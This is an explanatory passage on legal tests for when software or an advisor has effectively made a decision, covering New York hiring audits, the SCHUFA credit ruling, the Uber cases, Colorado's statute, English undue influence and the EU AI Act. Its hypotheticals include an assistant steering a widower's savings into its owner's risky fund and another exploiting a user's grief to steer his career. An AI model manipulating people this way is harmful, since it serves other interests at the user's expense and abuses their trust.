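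Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous because it also falls when the advice improves. Boudreaux sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. If Lena did the same, she would have a list of the options she thought of before the assistant supplied any.

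## Legal tests for when an algorithm or advisor has taken over a decision

Courts and regulators already decide whether an algorithm or advisor has played too large a part in a decision. Most of the recent rules cover institutions that use software to make decisions about other people, such as job applicants and borrowers. An older English doctrine and one part of the EU's AI Act cover people who make their own decisions under outside influence. Several of these rules depend on something close to the algorithm's or advisor's share of the causes of a decision, though none requires anyone to calculate it.

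### The heaviest criterion in a hiring decision

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to setting a threshold for an algorithm's share in a decision. Since July 2023, employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates in the city have had to obtain a recent independent audit of the tool for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

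The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, a phrase the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined in rules adopted in 2023. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, if the output is "weighted more than any other criterion", or if the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

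The condition about weight sets no fixed percentage. If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the total, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each, the law covers the score. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35 per cent, the score no longer meets that condition, even though few candidates' results may change.

An employer can get the same effect by regrouping its criteria. If the score counts for 40 per cent and three interview topics count for 20 per cent each, the score is the heaviest criterion, but it no longer is if the employer treats the three topics as one interview worth 60 per cent. The AI's share of Owen's decision to quit his job similarly depended on grouping.

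Software can also have a large influence on a decision when its declared weight is low. Suppose its scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while interviewers and test markers each give most candidates similar marks, with a standard deviation of 5. If the software's score counts for 30 per cent of the total, the other two marks count for 35 per cent each, and the three are unrelated, the software accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in candidates' totals. An outsider would need to see many decisions to discover this, as they would to estimate the weights people give to advice.

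A ranking can also rule out candidates regardless of how much weight the employer gives it afterwards. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company audits automated hiring tools, argued in public comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) that a candidate's rank strongly affects their chance of an offer. The hospital group NYU Langone Health commented that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, or about 29 for each. A recruiter facing such numbers might read from the top of the list and stop early, and most candidates would then lose their chance because of the ranking.

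Critics object that employers can escape the law by saying that they give the software less weight or that a person makes the final decision. Evidence on compliance is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without an audit might be breaking the law, might not use such software, or might have concluded that its software doesn't count. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers judge for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to publish their reasoning.

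Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

European law started with a stricter test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it must provide safeguards.

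The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule if one produces a score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

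The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's process was automated. To conclude that the score significantly affected the applicant, the judges relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

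That finding therefore showed how much the score mattered to applicants. It did not show that bank staff played no part, and the ruling didn't require that. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring, and the bank usually couldn't explain it.

As with Priya and her AI, it is easier to establish how often banks follow a score than how many decisions the score changes. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 80 of those 97 anyway because their incomes were too low, the score changed only 17 decisions.

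The finding also concerned only low scores, which is an advantage. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, which refuses all 200 with low scores and accepts half of the other 800. The entropy measure described earlier would give the bank 82 per cent of the causal responsibility, because a high score doesn't help to predict whether the bank will accept someone. The court's approach protects the 200 people whose low scores decided their applications, while an average over all applicants would hide what happened to them.

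### Human review in the Uber cases

A company can also put a person between the software and the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions could still count as automated.

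To decide whether a person's review of software output was only symbolic, a court needs to know what evidence the reviewer saw, how long she spent on it and whether she had the authority to reach a different answer. How often she agreed with the software isn't enough to show this. Suppose Grace and Tom both review expense claims with an assistant that is always right, and both agree with it on every claim, but only Grace reads the receipts. Their agreement rates would be the same even though only Grace checked the claims.

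The Dutch data protection authority later found that Uber had made some decisions with no review at all. In August 2026, it fined the company €824,990,000 in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority fined Uber for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for not telling them enough about those decisions.

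The decisions included temporary deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

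Uber has stopped the practices but appealed against the fine. Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent deactivation, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

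The denial about permanent deactivations raises the factual question of whether anyone at Uber considered those cases before the drivers lost their accounts. The figure of 126 is relevant to how serious the violation was, but not to whether software made the decisions. If the regulator is right, no person took part, so there is no credit to divide between a person and an algorithm. The 2023 ruling is more useful for judging reliance on AI because it concerned people who took part but may have contributed almost nothing.

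### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado has set a much lower threshold. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, imposes duties on businesses from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about people in seven areas, including jobs, housing, loans and health care. If software "materially influences" such a decision and the result is bad for the person, the business must explain the software's role within 30 days.

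The statute defines material influence with two conditions. The software's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a minimal one. It must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people, recommending an answer or constraining the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

California's new regulations, which take effect on the same day, are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a business uses software to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The kind of review that the Amsterdam court found symbolic would not count as human involvement.

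In the autumn, Colorado was still revising its rules on how much influence is more than minimal. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions. Under the broader one, a factor is minimal only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so software can count as more than minimal even when other factors matter more. Under the narrower one, a factor is minimal if it isn't substantial, and software may fall outside the law when independent factors play a significantly larger role. Neither definition gives a percentage, but a score that contributed 15 per cent of a lending decision would probably count as more than minimal under the broader definition and not under the narrower one.

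In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the October draft adopted the narrower definition. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports that choice but objects to a provision under which the state would presume material influence if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer could reach the same answer on independent grounds.

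This objection is correct but incomplete. If Grace looked at the assistant's answers before submitting her own, the state would presume that they had influenced her. But someone who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would never trigger the presumption, even though the software determined all her decisions.

But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and businesses can rebut this one. The August notice listed different rebuttal evidence for each of its two definitions. Under the broader definition, a business could show that the decision-maker recorded her own judgement before she saw the output. Judge–advisor experiments separate a person's own view from the advice in the same way. This evidence would rebut the presumption in Grace's case but not in Tom's.

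Under the narrower definition, a business could show that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood the subject and had authority to decide. This is weaker evidence of independence. A loan officer could see a low score, think badly of the applicant because of it, and then find support for a refusal in the file. She would meet all three conditions, although she might have approved the loan without seeing the score.

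The draft rules would also make some businesses disclose something like a causal share. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) give the example of an employer who tells a rejected applicant that a software score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. New York's weight condition wouldn't cover that software, because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. The disclosed weight would be the one the employer declared, which may be far from the software's real influence.

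After a bad outcome, a person can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". Irene, unlike Tom, would meet this last requirement, because she rejected the assistant's recommendations when the receipts contradicted them.

The state may not enforce the law on schedule. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI sued in April over the law that this one replaced, and that enforcement is suspended. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline for businesses. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 businesses will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

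The statute wouldn't apply to Lena's conversation about her mortgage, because it covers decisions that a business makes about a consumer, and she was deciding what to do with her own savings. It also exempts general-purpose chatbots that aren't marketed or intended for decisions about consumers, if their terms of use prohibit that use.

### Undue influence in English law

English courts have long been able to cancel a gift or contract that one person obtained by undue influence over another. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered a group of appeals that mostly involved wives who had agreed to let banks use their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. The wives later argued that their husbands had unduly influenced them.

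Some undue influence, such as a threat, is easy to recognise. But a husband may also take advantage of his wife's trust in private, leaving no record of what he said. The judges therefore explained that a court can infer undue influence if the wife proves that she placed trust and confidence in her husband over her finances and that the transaction calls for explanation. The burden then shifts to the other side to show that she acted freely.

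The law presumes that one person had influence over the other in some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, but not husband and wife. Even with this presumption, the patient or client still has to point to a transaction that calls for explanation. Otherwise, a doctor would have to justify every small gift from a patient, such as a box of chocolates.

The idea behind this requirement comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman who had joined a religious order gave almost all her property to its head. A gift needs explaining when friendship, charity or other ordinary motives can't account for its size. A wife risking her home for her husband's business isn't enough to meet the requirement. The judges in *Etridge* pointed out that she often has good reasons, because the family may live on what the business earns.

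These two facts don't measure how much of the wife's decision came from her husband. His share could be 100 per cent when she buys a kettle he recommended, but no court would intervene. The law doesn't require a counterfactual test either. In *UCB Corporate Services v Williams* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a wife could rely on undue influence even if she would have signed without it. The wrong lay in how her consent was obtained, so the court didn't have to work out what she would otherwise have done.

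Independent advice can help to show that a wife acted freely. The judges in *Etridge* set out what a solicitor should do before she signs: meet her without her husband, explain the documents and the risk, and make it clear that she has a choice. But they also said that advice isn't conclusive, because someone can understand a transaction completely and still enter it under another person's influence. A solicitor can correct a wife's mistaken belief that she is risking only £10,000, but may not be able to make her feel free to refuse her husband if she never has.

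Suppose Walter, a retired widower, has let a single AI assistant manage his financial planning for three years. On its recommendation, he moves £180,000 of his £200,000 in savings into a risky fund owned by the company that runs the assistant. Walter trusted the assistant with his finances, and ordinary motives don't easily explain why a retired man would risk nearly all his savings. If a court applied the doctrine here, the company would have to show that he decided freely.

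Lena would have no such claim. She trusted her assistant too, and it may have contributed as much to her decision as Walter's did to his, but paying off part of a mortgage is an ordinary thing to do. Walter's claim might fail too. The doctrine developed around relationships between people, so his lawyers would have to persuade a court that his trust in a chatbot gave the company behind it influence over him. Showing that he had consulted a second chatbot probably wouldn't help the company much if both ran on the same model.

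### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with influence by AI systems directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that have this effect. Four further conditions narrow the ban:

- the distortion must be material
- the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision
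- it must cause her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken
- the decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

The condition about the decision is a counterfactual test, so it is weak when any one of several causes would have been enough. A company could argue that a customer's friends would have talked her into the same investment anyway. The condition is also hard to prove for one person. A regulator could use a trial like Greubel and colleagues' experiment with two funds to show that a chatbot changes decisions, but not to identify everyone whose decision it changed.

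Colin's case shows how much depends on the ban's other conditions. The remark about his mother looks like a manipulative technique, and it changed his decision. Its share of the causes was tiny, but the ban sets no minimum. The regulator would have difficulty proving harm. If Colin becomes a contented nurse, the ban may not apply, even though the assistant exploited his grief to steer him into nursing.

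An honest mistake might not qualify either. If Lena's assistant had been wrong about the early repayment fine by accident, nobody would have used a purposefully deceptive technique.

### Whose autonomy the law protects

These tests look for different things, and each leaves some kinds of influence out.

| Rule | What someone has to establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The software's output is the only criterion, the heaviest one, or overrules the others | Strong influence from a score with a low declared weight |
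| SCHUFA | The lender relies strongly on an automated score | How many applicants the lender would have refused anyway |
| Uber, 2023 | No person genuinely reviewed the decision | A careful reviewer whom the software has already swayed |
| Colorado | The output was more than a minimal factor and affected the outcome | Influence from software that only summarises information |
| Undue influence | Someone abused another's trust, which a court may infer from the relationship and the transaction | An advisor who shapes many ordinary-looking decisions |
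| EU AI Act | A manipulative technique changed a decision, with significant harm done or likely | Manipulation that does no significant harm |

The rules on hiring, credit scores, drivers' accounts and consequential decisions in Colorado all protect the person whom the decision is about, so they can benefit Priya's loan applicants but not Priya. If she approves whatever the software recommends, the rules address the risk that an applicant may be refused unfairly, and nobody has to establish whether she has lost her own ability to judge a loan. A requirement for real human review might preserve that ability, but only as a side effect. A bank could also replace Priya with the software and still satisfy the GDPR, if it got applicants' explicit consent and had proper safeguards for automated decisions.

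Only undue influence and the ban on manipulation protect the autonomy of the person deciding, and under neither is a large share a wrong in itself. Maya's pharmacist and Nadia's assistant both had very large shares, but neither abused anyone's trust or used a manipulative technique.

Both rules also require someone to have used their influence, so they would do little to help Hannah as long as the company behind her assistant doesn't interfere with her choices.
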